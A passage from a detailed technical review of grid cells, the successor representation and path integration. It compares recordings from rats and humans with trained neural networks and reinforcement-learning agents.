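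Whether grid cells appeared depended on what the network was trained to report. Networks that reported x and y coordinates, a distance and angle, or the activity of plain bell-shaped place cells all learned to path-integrate without developing grid cells. Lattices appeared only when the simulated place cells had a surround, and only with a narrow range of surrounds. The earlier papers described each place cell's response as the difference of two equally tall bell curves, but this produced no grids when Schaeffer and colleagues tried it. The published code used a slightly different formula, which first scaled each curve so that its values across all the place cells added up to 1. In a dense search of the unscaled surrounds favoured by theory, only one of 1,086 runs did as well as the formula in the code, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random starts did badly.

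Schaeffer and colleagues also tried more realistic place cells, with several fields each and a wide range of field sizes. The networks tracked position as accurately as before but no longer formed grid cells. Almost every network that did form grids had a single module, and the width of the simulated place fields determined its spacing.

Sorscher's group published a reply, and the critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, answered with two papers in 2023. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* repeated the claim that path-integrating networks almost never form grids unless researchers insert them by other means. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

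Sorscher and colleagues describe the surround and the rule against negative values as essential, so neither side holds that path integration alone produces hexagons. They disagree about whether these additions are realistic. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround as a property of the connections, with grid cells exciting the place cells for the animal's current position and inhibiting those for positions nearby. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for precise settings rules out the model, since a brain could have those settings. They are more concerned about the unrealistic place cells, because there is no evidence so far for the link between place and grid cells that the model needs.

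### Why a module consists of shifted copies

Path integration is a more plausible explanation for grid modules than for hexagonal firing patterns. For example, a module of three cells could represent numbered positions on a track, with the first cell firing at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, the second at 1, 4 and 7, and the third at 2, 5 and 8. A second module has four cells and repeats every four positions. At position 7, the second cell of the first module and the fourth cell of the second module are active. Wherever the animal is, one step to the right moves the activity in each module to the next cell, or from the last cell back to the first.

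These seven cells can distinguish 12 positions, because the pair of active cells repeats only after 12 positions. With a third module of five cells, the resulting 12 cells can distinguish 60 positions, while 12 place cells with one field each would distinguish only 12.

A single module is an inefficient code for position, though. Each cell in the three-cell module responds the same way at positions 1, 4 and 7, so adding a hundred cells with the same spacing would not help to tell these positions apart. Giving each cell its own spacing, or scattering its fields at random, would distinguish far more positions with the same number of cells. But an animal would then need to know the whole combination of active cells to work out which cells should be active after a step, and would have to learn this separately for each combination. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that cells with several irregular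 fields are the most efficient code overall, and that grid cells are the most efficient code that also permits path integration.

The trained networks support this part of the argument. A model that only has to encode position, using place cells with a surround, produces lattices with mixed orientations. The lattices line up in a single module when a recurrent network also has to path-integrate, with the same kind of place cells as its target.

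### From eigenvectors to path integration

The eigenvectors of the SR are close to a path-integrating code. On a ring of 12 positions, for example, a clockwise step shifts a wave that fits around the ring once by a twelfth of its length, or 30 degrees, without changing its height. A random walk leaves the wave in place and multiplies its height by cos 30°, or 0.87, at each step. Both processes have the same waves as eigenvectors, but the random walk captures only how fast each wave fades, not how far a step moves it.

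An agent that keeps the directed version can track its position. The wave and a copy shifted by a quarter of a wavelength act like the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a clock hand. The hand turns 30 degrees forwards with each clockwise step and 30 degrees back with each anticlockwise step. Yu, Behrens and Burgess generalised the SR approach in a similar way, and Dorrell and Whittington credit them with showing that directed transitions can support path integration.

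This is the closest link between the SR's eigenvectors and path integration, but it keeps most of the eigenvectors' problems. The pair encodes position in the relative size of two values, which may be negative, rather than by which of many cells is active. Many of the patterns are still stripes. The shared waves also require every step to have the same effect everywhere. This fails at a wall, where a blocked step to the right followed by a step to the left leaves the agent one step left of where it started.

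### Why there are several modules

Dorrell and Whittington argue that several modules appear only if the code is judged by a non-linear measure. Under a linear measure, a code's score keeps improving as the activity patterns of two positions move further apart, even if the positions are already easy to distinguish. Their alternative measures the confusion between two positions as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between their activity patterns. With σ = 1, increasing d from 0 to 1 reduces confusion from 1 to 0.61, while increasing it from 3 to 4 reduces it by only about 0.01. The best code therefore mainly separates the positions that are hardest to distinguish, which favours combinations of modules.

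They tested this by optimising codes with non-negative firing and a fixed limit on total activity:

| Measure of the code | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Non-linear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

These results hold when neurons are scarce. When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are the better code in every case. Dorrell and Whittington therefore describe grid cells as an accurate code for position that a non-linear process can read and the animal can update from its own movements, using little activity and no negative firing rates.

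This account does not involve predicting future visits. Path integration does involve predicting the next position, but from a known movement, whereas the SR averages over all the movements an animal might make.

*Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), an earlier paper by Dorrell, Whittington and others, explains why the modules are hexagonal. A good code uses waves within a limited band of lengths, and a hexagonal arrangement fits the most waves into that band. This packing has no role in the eigenvector equation. The advantage of a hexagonal arrangement depends on the number of neurons. When the code had to separate very close positions, modules of 100 neurons were hexagonal but modules of 64 were not.

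Few models produce several modules without having them built in. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) reports spacings that differ by factors of about 1.5, but its network is already divided into separate blocks, and the range of spacings depends on them. In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington count only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, their own and one by Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized the earlier networks. Both use the same non-linear measure, so they don't independently confirm each other. A 2025 model by Khona, Chandra and Fiete also produces modules, from local interactions between neurons whose properties vary smoothly across the cortex. It addresses how modules could form but not what they are for.

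### Networks that don't need their grid units

Some trained networks path-integrate without relying on their grid-like units. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues, who found that units with band-like firing seemed to do the path integration, and that the network could keep track of position without the hexagonal units. Chu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the network splits movement across the floor into two directions and tracks each with its own ring of units. A unit that tracks one direction fires in bands. The network then combines these bands into hexagonal patterns because the place-cell target rewards them.

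This makes such networks weaker evidence that grid cells exist to path-integrate. The hexagonal units look like grid cells but seem to be a by-product of the format required for the network's position output.

The brain probably works differently. In the standard hand-built models, each grid cell excites conjunctive cells that share its lattice. A conjunctive cell that prefers north sends its signal to the grid cell whose lattice lies slightly further north. When the animal moves north, the conjunctive cells that prefer north become more active and shift the grid cells' activity in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington cite recordings by Vollan and colleagues in which spike timing suggests that the two types of cell are connected in this way. No trained network has yet developed the same mechanism.

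### Objections to the path-integration account

All three reviewers whose reviews eLife published with Dorrell and Whittington's article thought it overstated the experimental evidence. In the most precise experiment, removing a type of receptor from regions next to the hippocampus in mice disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. One reviewer pointed out that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents, so other interpretations remain possible. The reviewer also noted that grids become irregular in large or three-dimensional spaces, where animals still keep track of their position to some extent. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims but still think the evidence as a whole points to path integration.

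The reviewer also questioned whether real modules consist of exact copies. A 2025 study by Redman and colleagues found small but consistent differences in spacing and orientation between grid cells in the same module, and other studies have found that a cell's peak firing rate varies systematically from field to field. Such differences would help a module distinguish positions that exact copies would confuse. Dorrell and Whittington reply that the variation in orientation is compatible with their account, because Sorscher's path-integrating networks show similar variation, but they have no explanation for the differences in peak rate.

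The last objection is that a theory which naturally yields one module may explain only one module, and that the existence of several might need a separate explanation. Dorrell and Whittington accept that they could be wrong about this, but they don't know of a competing explanation.

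## Do grid cells change with their surroundings as the eigenvectors predict?

Grid cells change with their surroundings partly as the eigenvectors predict. Walls distort recorded grids in several of the ways that they distort the eigenvectors of M, which is the theory's best evidence about grid cells. This evidence doesn't depend on the eigenvectors being hexagonal, because the experiments compare patterns in one room, or one part of a room, with patterns in another. But the eigenvectors predict the effects of an animal's habits less well than the effects of walls, and models without a successor representation reproduce most of the effects of walls.

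### Squares, circles and trapezoids

Krupic and colleagues published the main experiment on room shape in 2015. Julija Krupic explains in Serious Science's *Internal metric of space is influenced by geometry of environment* that they recorded grid cells while rats moved around square, circular, hexagonal and trapezoidal enclosures, and that the trapezoid had the clearest effect.

In the square, the lattices tended to line up with the walls, while in the circle their orientations varied much more. When the experimenters rotated the square, the lattices turned with the walls rather than staying aligned with landmarks further away.

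The SR predicts all of this because walls determine which steps are possible. In a square room, the waves run parallel to the walls. In a circular room, rotating an eigenvector by any angle gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so no orientation is favored. Stachenfeld and colleagues found this difference in their simulations, as did de Cothi and Barry in their boundary-based model. De Cothi and Barry's simulated grid cells scored 0.17 in the square and 0.04 in the circle on a measure that is zero when all orientations are equally common.

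In real rats, the grid isn't exactly aligned with the walls. *Framing the grid* (Krupic, Bauza and colleagues, 2016) reports a tilt of typically 7.5 to 8.8 degrees. A product of one wave along each wall has no tilt, so the theory could produce a tilt only by arbitrarily mixing patterns that share an eigenvalue.

Krupic and colleagues divided the trapezoid into two halves of equal area and compared the autocorrelograms of each cell's firing in the two halves. The autocorrelograms were less alike than those from the two halves of a square. De Cothi and Barry repeated the analysis on 160 eigenvectors and found an average correlation of 0.68 between the halves of the square and 0.47 between those of the trapezoid. Among the few eigenvectors classified as grid cells, the average gridness score was 0.16 in the broad half of the trapezoid and −0.30 in the narrow half, compared with 0.19 and 0.22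 in the two halves of the square. Recorded grids also lose more regularity at the narrow end.

The eigenvectors behave like this because each has a single eigenvalue for the whole room. In the 10 × 10 room, the eigenvalue was the average of two cosines, one for the wave in each direction. Where a room narrows, the wave across it has to get shorter, which lowers its cosine. The wave along the room then has to get longer to keep the average the same, so the pattern can't have the same shape at both ends.

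However, the spacing of recorded and simulated grids changes in opposite directions. Krupic and colleagues report that recorded lattices expand and rotate towards the narrow end. As an illustration, they describe fields 40 cm apart in the broad part and 50 cm apart in the narrow part. Simulated eigenvector patterns are on average more tightly packed in the narrow part. The theory still passes the usual test, because a low correlation between the halves shows only that they differ, not how.

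In a later experiment, Krupic's group slanted only the left wall of a rectangular room. The grid fields near that wall shifted, but those on the other side changed little (Medical Xpress, 2018). An eigenvector depends on the shape of the whole room, so one would expect at least some change throughout. The expected change at the far side could be small for some patterns, so this result is only mild evidence against the theory.

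### Human memory in a trapezoid

If distorted grids give a distorted sense of space, people should misremember places in a trapezoidal room. Bellmund, de Cothi and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in *Deforming the metric of cognitive maps distorts memory*. The 37 participants wore headsets and walked on a low-friction platform. They learned the positions of six objects in a square room and six in a trapezoid of about the same area, whose parallel walls were 36 and 8 virtual metres long.

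Participants placed objects less accurately in the trapezoid (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.4 to 2.1 virtual metres). Within the trapezoid, they did worse in the narrow half. Bellmund and colleagues had predicted both results by decoding locations from 50 simulated eigenvector patterns. Distance from the walls doesn't explain the errors, because objects in the trapezoid were closer to a wall, which usually improves memory.

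Participants then estimated the distances between pairs of objects, first by walking the distance in a circular room and later with a slider on a screen. They judged the same distance to be longer in the narrow half of the trapezoid than in the broad half. Bellmund and colleagues assume that the brain measures distance by how far the grid pattern advances between two places. If so, more tightly packed fields make a distance seem longer, so the result fits the eigenvectors.

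The human distance estimates don't fit the rat data. Rats' grid fields are further apart at the narrow end, so Krupic and colleagues infer that distances there should seem shorter. The human estimates therefore support the eigenvector account of grid cells only if human grids deform in the opposite direction to rat grids. Bellmund and colleagues didn't record any neurons, so their study can't show whether they do. The errors in placing objects fit either direction, since both distortions would make the grid's information less accurate.

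Participants also judged distances to be shorter in the trapezoid as a whole than in the square, but this evidence is weak. For the walking task, Bellmund and colleagues report a t-value of 1.44 and a p-value of 0.025 from a resampling method, but a standard t-test would give a p-value of about 0.16. Their statistical comparison of models also compares the eigenvectors only with the hypothesis of no difference, and any theory of distorted grids would fit the data better than that hypothesis.

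### The hairpin maze

Derdikman and colleagues (2009) recorded grid cells in a box 1.5 metres square, then inserted nine parallel walls to turn it into a zigzag maze of ten alleys. Rats foraged in the open box for 20 minutes, ran through the maze in alternating directions for two 20-minute sessions, and then returned to the open box. *Head direction maps remain stable despite grid map fragmentation* describes the experiment and analyses some of the data further.

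The hexagonal lattice broke up in the maze. The map reset sharply each time the rat turned into a new alley. The same pattern appeared in every second alley, where the rat was running in the same direction, so a table of correlations between alleys looked like a checkerboard. But the preferred directions of 61 head direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way, changed by a median of only 8.8 degrees.

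For a random walk, the maze is roughly one long corridor folded nine times. If a whole number of half-waves fits into each alley, the wave has a crest or trough at every turn and all ten alleys have the same pattern. If the maze as a whole holds one more half-wave, the pattern shifts by a tenth of a wavelength between alternate alleys, which still leaves a correlation of about cos 36°, or 0.8. The shift can be much larger between neighbouring alleys, which the corridor crosses in opposite directions, and the middle two have almost exactly opposite patterns. Waves that nearly fit the alleys therefore repeat better in alternate alleys than in adjacent ones.

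Other waves don't repeat so neatly. Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated 100 eigenvectors and report that alternating patterns were the most common among many. The averaged correlations form a checkerboard that looks like the one from the rats, but the simulated effect could be much weaker because its colour scale stops at 0.1, while the rats' scale goes up to 1. The recorded patterns also depended on whether the rat was running outbound or inbound, but an eigenvector over places has the same value at each place in both directions.

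Derdikman also ran a control to separate the effect of the walls from that of the running habit. The Kavli Foundation's *For Navigation, Study Finds the Brain Relies on a Series of Maps* describes how rats learned to run the same zigzag route in the box without the walls. Their grid cells kept the same map as when the rats ran freely in the open.

This result is hard to reconcile with the SR. A rat that always follows the zigzag makes almost the same transitions with or without walls, so M should be almost the same too. Grid cells could instead reflect a random walk over all physically possible steps, as most of the simulations assume. That version fits the result, but its M no longer predicts where this particular rat will go.

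### Two joined rooms

Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, recorded 85 grid cells from eight rats in two identical 90 cm square compartments joined by a corridor. The rats had up to 20 sessions, at most one a day. In each session the experimenters swapped the compartments between two 40-minute trials, so that the rats couldn't use smells or scratches on the walls to work out which side they were on.

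At first, the cells fired in the same pattern in both compartments. As the rats gained experience, the two patterns grew less alike (the correlation between session number and similarity was −0.67). To identify the new pattern, Carpenter and colleagues fitted two ideal lattices to each map, one that repeated in each compartment and one that continued across both. In the first five sessions, only the repeating lattice fitted better than lattices with random offsets between the compartments, while in the last five only the continuous lattice did.

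Carpenter and colleagues think the grid was becoming a consistent measure of distance across the whole environment. A rat that keeps track of its movements through the corridor can work out that the second compartment is a different place, and can gradually correct its map. In support, they found that the lattices were more global in the third of each compartment nearest the corridor, where less path-integration error would have built up.

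Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that the grid was becoming a map of connections instead. They started with eigenvectors learned for a single compartment and copied into both, then let the model learn the whole environment. The patterns in the two compartments lost their similarity, which fell to around zero, and increasingly resembled a continuous lattice. The simulated change from local to global patterns looks like the recorded one, but Stachenfeld and colleagues imposed its starting point by making the two compartments match.

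The difference between the near and far thirds isn't decisive, because an agent that learns M one step at a time would also learn about the connection first near the corridor. The regularity of the lattices is more informative. Carpenter and colleagues found that it rose with experience, whereas Stachenfeld and colleagues write that it fell and attribute this to the way barriers disturb the eigenvectors. Carpenter and colleagues plotted how far gridness in the compartments fell short of gridness in an ordinary square box, and this shortfall shrank until it was no longer significant. The falling line on that plot could easily be mistaken for a fall in regularity. The rise in regularity favours the idea that grid cells measure distance over the idea that they map connections.

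An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by lengthening the corridor without moving the compartments. Once the rats had learned the new layout, the offset between the two lattices would stay the same if the grid reflects a consistent measure of distance, but would change if it reflects a map of connections.

In *Integration of grid maps in merged environments*, Wernle, Waaga and colleagues let rats form separate grid maps in two compartments, each one metre by two, and then removed the wall between them. The grid patterns stayed largely the same along the far walls but changed near the old partition. Eigenvectors fit this result less easily, because each one depends on the layout of the whole merged room and is much less likely to preserve two separately learned patterns joined in the middle.

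### Goals and habits

Reward isn't part of M, so in theory it can affect the eigenvectors only by changing behaviour. In a corridor, for example, a wave with λ = 0.9 is about 14 steps long. Where the agent stays put half the time, the wave has to satisfy 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.5 cos θ, so cos θ = 0.8 and the wave is about ten steps long. Firing fields should therefore be closer together wherever an animal lingers, and fields around a goal should move towards it.

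Recorded grid fields do move this way. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues trained four rats to find food in three new wells each day on a circular board 120 cm across. They identified 56 grid cells, with an average spacing of 35 cm, and compared unrewarded sessions before and after about 40 learning trials. *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals* reports that many grid fields moved towards the goals.

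The supplement, *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goal* (2019), explains how the researchers measured the movement. They paired each field with the nearest field in the later session and ignored any pair more than 20 cm apart, so the largest shift they could record was a little over half the grid spacing. They scored attraction as the change in the field's distance from the goal divided by the sum of its distances before and after the move, and reduced the score if the field moved at an angle. A field that moved straight towards a goal, from 20 cm away to 15 cm, would score 5/35, or 0.14. They also checked that the shifts weren't an artefact of the rats spending more time near the goals or moving differently there.

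The SR predicts the direction of these shifts, but two other findings are harder for it to explain. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that place fields also shifted towards the goals but had reset by the next day, while the grid remained deformed. If place fields are columns of M and grid patterns are its eigenvectors, one can't keep the change while the other loses it. And according to Nautilus, the grids didn't change steadily from the old pattern to the new one as the rats learned, although small corrections to M should make them do so.

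Two other experiments also found that important places affect grid cells. *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* compares rats foraging freely with rats doing a memory task. In the memory task, the map changed to include the learned reward location and encoded positions near it more accurately. *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion* reports that fields converged on a home box placed in the arena, but the map as a whole stayed the same. It also points out that the reward experiment used different environments for foraging and the memory task, so the reward may not have caused all of the change.

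The effects of goals therefore give little support to the objection that real grids are too robust for the theory, because those effects are noticeable and go in the direction the theory predicts. One-way habits support the objection better. If an agent in a corridor of ten positions steps right 60% of the time, the waves in every eigenvector except the flat one shrink by a factor of about 1.22 with each step to the right, or about sixfold over the whole corridor. A mild preference should thus make a simulated grid cell fire far more strongly at one end. Yet Derdikman's rats kept their usual map when they followed a completely fixed route in the open box. Habits may still have some effect, since Carpenter and colleagues found irregular firing in their corridor and thought the rats' stereotyped running there was the likely cause.

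### Do other models predict the same distortions?

Most of the distortions caused by walls also appear in models that make no long-range predictions. In a model Krupic and colleagues published in 2014, boundary inputs push firing fields away from the walls. They say this implied that lattices would align with walls and become less regular in a trapezoid. The model was published a year before the trapezoid recordings, and the SR simulations came two years after the recordings.

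*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells* describes a model that learns to cluster experiences. The model's average gridness was 0.22 lower in a trapezoid than in a square, and 0.13 lower on the narrow side of the trapezoid than on the broad side. *Modeling the Effect of Environmental Geometries on Grid Cell Representations* reports a similar pattern, with scores of 0.05 and 0.14 in the two halves of the trapezoid and about 0.2 in both halves of the square.

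Results from the hairpin maze don't favor the SR over other models either. In *Probabilistic Learning by Rodent Grid Cells*, a model that learns a single map of the maze produced tables of correlations between alleys. These tables correlated with those from rats at 0.92 for one running direction and 0.95 for the other. The correlations fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when tables for opposite directions were compared, so the model captures a dependence on direction that eigenvectors over places lack. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* reproduces the fragmentation in the maze and simulates the two rooms joined by a corridor.

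Of the rival models, an attractor network fits best with path integration. In this model, connections between grid cells sustain a bump of activity, the animal's movements move the bump from cell to cell, and walls and landmarks correct its position. A wall in an unexpected place would shift the bump nearby, which would explain why Krupic's slanted wall and Wernle's missing one had mostly local effects. *Symmetries and asymmetries in the neural encoding of 3D space* similarly proposes that grids stretch when experimenters slightly stretch a familiar room because the animal has learned to associate the walls with the self-motion signals that position the fields.

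Attractor networks and the SR make different predictions for an animal that encounters the same environment twice. In *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, mice ran through a series of virtual environments, one of which appeared twice with others in between. About half the time, the grid cells formed a different map the second time. This can happen in an attractor network because landmarks pull only weakly on the bump, so its position also depends on where it was in the previous environment. Under the SR, the same surroundings and behaviour should give the same M.

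The two accounts also make different predictions about the relations between cells. In the attractor network, an error in the bump's position affects every cell in the module, so the cells' lattices deform together and keep their offsets. Eigenvectors need not keep theirs, because each one has to fit the new walls separately. The recordings fit the attractor network better, because the offsets within a module stay the same from room to room and, according to *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping*, across different behaviours too. carboncopiesorg, in *Dynamic Reference Frames in the Brain’s Internal Map*, describes mice searching for a lever in the dark. Once a mouse reached the lever, the whole grid pattern re-anchored to it mid-trial in 23 of 24 sessions, and the offsets between cells stayed the same.

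## Do trained agents contain these patterns, or does the analyst compute them?

The simulated rats whose eigenvectors researchers compare with grid cells have no neurons, so nobody asks whether the patterns are really inside them. The question does arise for deep reinforcement learners, which are agents controlled by a neural network. Such a network has hidden units between its inputs and its outputs, and researchers can map each unit's activity across a room much as Hafting mapped a neuron's. When a paper reports place-like or grid-like patterns in a trained network, it can mean any of three things:

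- Individual hidden units have activity maps that look like the firing maps of neurons.
- The researchers calculated the patterns from the network's outputs after training.
- The designers calculated the patterns themselves and gave them to the agent to use.

Only a pattern in the hidden units shows that the network learned to represent space that way, though the other two can look just as convincing in a figure.

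### Eigenvectors from a network's predictions

Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, trained a three-layer network to predict the next position of an agent wandering in a room of 10 × 10 positions. The agent could step to any of the eight neighbouring positions, or to any of five from a wall and three from a corner. The network had 100 input units, one for each position, 100 hidden units, and 100 outputs that gave the probability of each possible next position. They trained it on 50,000 pairs, each a position and a randomly chosen neighbour.

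After training, Stoewer and colleagues fed in every position in turn and stacked the 100 output vectors into a table. They used this table to build M over ten steps and calculated its eigenvectors. They displayed 30 of these and judged by eye that they resembled grid cells. They didn't calculate gridness scores, and de Cothi and Barry's results for square rooms suggest that most of the patterns would have scored below zero.

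These eigenvectors are not evidence about the hidden units, which affect them only through the network's outputs. The output for position s estimates row s of the transition matrix T. If the estimates are right, the stacked outputs are T, and anyone who calculates M from T gets the same eigenvectors. Stopping the calculation after ten steps changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors.

Tallying which position follows which would have worked too. With 50,000 samples, each position comes up about 500 times, so in the middle of the room each of its eight neighbours follows it about 62 times. The tallied frequencies would typically be within 0.015 of the true probability, 0.125. Their eigenvectors would look about as grid-like as the network's, even though a tally has no hidden units.

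Two tiny networks for the three-position corridor make the same point. Both predict the next position perfectly, but their hidden units behave differently:

| Agent's position | Hidden units, network A | Hidden units, network B | Predicted chance of left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | ½, 0, ½ |
| Right | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, ½, ½ |

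In network A, each hidden unit is active at one position, like a place cell. In network B, each hidden unit is active at two positions, and the second unit is active at both ends of the corridor. An analyst who builds M from the outputs will find the eigenvector (1, 0, −1) for both networks, although none of the six hidden units has that activity pattern.

Stoewer and colleagues also tried smaller hidden layers and got very similar results, as one would expect if the outputs remained accurate. A small hidden layer might still make a network learn eigenvectors. If a purely linear network has too few hidden units to store T exactly, it minimizes squared error by keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Even then, each hidden unit could carry any mixture of those eigenvectors, because the output layer can undo the mixing. Stoewer and colleagues didn't map their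 hidden units, so their work doesn't show what those units carried.

They also point out that their patterns vary in orientation, as grid cell lattices do. Some of this variety could come from sampling error, because tiny errors in the learned probabilities are enough to determine how the software mixes patterns that share an eigenvalue. For example, two broad stripes running north to south can combine with two running east to west into a diagonal pattern.

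Building M from the outputs is still a good way to find out what a network predicts. Stoewer and colleagues did this for an artificial language of 40 words in five classes, with three rules about which class could follow which. The table of outputs clearly showed that the network wrongly predicted adjectives after nouns. None of the rules allows anything to follow a noun, so the network probably had no examples to learn from and made an arbitrary prediction.

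### Networks that learn from reward

The network in the square room learned from correct answers, without choosing actions or receiving rewards, so it was not a reinforcement learner. Stoewer and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learner, but used it only for a comparison with place cells. It was a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. It moved through a copy of Alvernhe's detour maze, drawn on a 15 × 15 grid with 94 open positions and rewards where the rats' food had been.

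The researchers turned the network's action probabilities into a table of transitions and calculated M from that. The resulting maps were compact for positions near a reward. For positions in the middle of the maze, they stretched along the main corridor and were weakest in the side arms, which the agent had learned to avoid. Stoewer and colleagues describe the maps as very similar to the firing of place cells in rats.

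However, each of these maps shows where the agent is likely to go from a chosen starting position, so it is a row of M, while a place cell's firing map corresponds to a column. When an agent has strong habits, rows and columns stretch in opposite directions, so if the theory is right, a real place cell's firing map should look different from the maps in the figure.

Some agents learn the SR itself, so M is one of the network's outputs and an analyst doesn't have to compute it. *CoBeL-RL*, which describes software for simulating such agents, gives an example. After an agent had explored without a particular goal, its predictions from the starting position covered mainly the nearby states. After it had learned to reach a goal, they covered the path there. The predictions changed with behaviour, as the theory requires, but this again describes the network's predictions, not how its hidden units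 represent space.

An agent can also use eigenvectors calculated from its own predictions. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Machado and others in which a network learns the SR, from images if necessary, and the program then extracts the SR's eigenvectors. Bonus rewards based on these eigenvectors encourage the agent to explore. The eigenvectors affect this agent's behavior only because its designers included the calculation in the program.

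### Eigenvectors as ready-made features

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues use the idea that grid cells are eigenvectors as a design principle. They calculate the eigenvectors of a random walk, call them grid cells and give them to an agent as features. The agent estimates both immediate rewards and long-term values as weighted sums of these features.

The three-position corridor shows why this is useful. Suppose there is a reward of 1 at the right-hand end. In terms of the corridor's three eigenvectors, the reward is

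(0, 0, 1) = ⅓ (1, 1, 1) − ½ (1, 0, −1) + ⅙ (1, −2, 1)

The values are the sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its weight and by its eigenvalue in M (10, 1.82 and 0.69 respectively). This gives (2.54, 3.10, 4.36), the same answer as multiplying M by the reward. If the reward moves to the left-hand end, the weight −½ becomes +½ and the other weights stay the same. An agent with these features has to learn only how the reward breaks down into patterns, because the eigenvalues supply the long-term predictions.

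Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested the idea in a maze with 84 free cells and four possible moves, giving 336 cell-action pairs. They used the 128 eigenvectors that vary most slowly across these pairs as features. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps during a million-step run. They ran each agent with five random seeds.

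The researchers built two versions of the agent. For the first, they calculated the features from a random walk of a million steps and trained a network to produce them from an image of the maze. The second recorded its own moves, built its features after 5,000 steps and recalculated them every 1,000 steps. Both stayed close to the maximum return, with only brief drops when the goal moved. The two comparison agents, a deep Q-network and SimpleSF, which learns successor features from images, lost most of their return each time.

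The comparison was unfair. The version that saw images had a complete description of the maze before it began, and the other version always knew which cell it was in, while the competing agents had to work everything out from images. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a bound on what such features can achieve. They say a fair comparison would require an agent that learns the features from images alone.

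The method can also make an agent avoid a safe route to a reward, because its values are those of an agent that moves at random. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can reach a piece of cheese only through a narrow corridor with walls of lava. The mouse could walk straight through, but one moving at random would probably step into the lava. The corridor therefore has a negative value, and a mouse that relies on these values never enters it. For this reason, the researchers removed the lava from their test maze, leaving a single positive reward, which guarantees that the agent can find its way if the values are exact.

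### Do the features need to look like grid cells?

This design does not depend on its features resembling neurons. The calculation works because a random step only rescales each eigenvector, whether its map shows stripes, a checkerboard or hexagons. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues prove more generally that the long-term predictions follow directly from any set of features that a step turns into mixtures of one another. A designer could replace the 128 eigenvectors with 128 scrambled combinations of them, and the agent could still represent exactly the same values, although it might learn the weights at a different speed. Most of the scrambled maps would be irregular blotches, unlike the firing pattern of a grid cell.

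The features that worked are also less like grid cells than their name suggests. A grid cell's firing map has one value for each place, while these features have four, one for each action the agent could take there. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues explain that features of places alone would fail because the agent would have to learn separate reward weights for each action. If walls next to the goal meant that no step north ever reached it, all the weights for "north" would be zero. The agent would then value going north at zero everywhere in the maze, even where north was the right way to go.

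Weighting each transition by how often the agent had made it did not help either. The second version did worse with these weights than when it recorded only which transitions were possible. Unlike the record of possible transitions, which described the maze, the frequencies reflected the agent's routes to its current goal.

*EDEN* (2025) describes another agent that receives a grid code instead of developing one. Its input is simulated grid-cell activity, and in a complex virtual room it did better than agents trained on camera images. Agents that received plain position coordinates had the lowest success rate. Coordinates also specify the agent's location, so the format of the information seems to matter. Testing whether hexagonal grids in particular explain the advantage would require comparing them with other codes that spread position over many units, including square grids.

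### Place-like units in trained agents

Place-like units appear in agents that nobody designed to have them. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) trained deep Q-networks to find an unmarked goal from images alone, in a virtual box 2.75 metres across. They mapped the activity of the 50 units in the last hidden layer by placing the agent at every point of a 25 × 25 grid, facing each of six directions. A unit counted as place-like if it was active in less than half of the box and its field stayed in the same place whichever way the agent faced.

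Whether these units appeared depended on how the agent moved. Agents that chose compass directions, such as north, developed place-like units, whose fields tended to cluster around the goal. Agents that could only turn left, turn right or go forwards developed none. They learned the task about as fast but did worse from starting points they hadn't encountered in training. When the goal was a visible object that kept changing position, even agents that chose compass directions developed few place-like units.

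Training an agent to predict can also produce place fields. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) added a prediction module to a deep Q-network. One part of the network compresses an image of the agent's surroundings into a short list of numbers, which the rest of the network uses to choose actions. The module was trained to predict how that list would change after the next action. When the discount factor γ is above zero, the module's training target is a discounted sum over future steps, much like successor features.

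In an 8 × 8 room, units in the prediction module developed localised fields. On a circular track, where the agent earned rewards for running clockwise, the fields shifted backwards and became skewed, as Mehta found in rats. They were also more common near the reward. This is probably the closest a deep agent's units have come to matching the predictive account of place cells, and the researchers didn't calculate M or put the fields in by hand.

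Fang and Stachenfeld found far fewer place fields without the predictive task. But only that task trains the prediction module, so without it the module keeps its random initial connections. The comparison therefore shows that training produced the fields, but not that training on prediction produces them better than training on something else. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents developed place-like units without any predictive side task.

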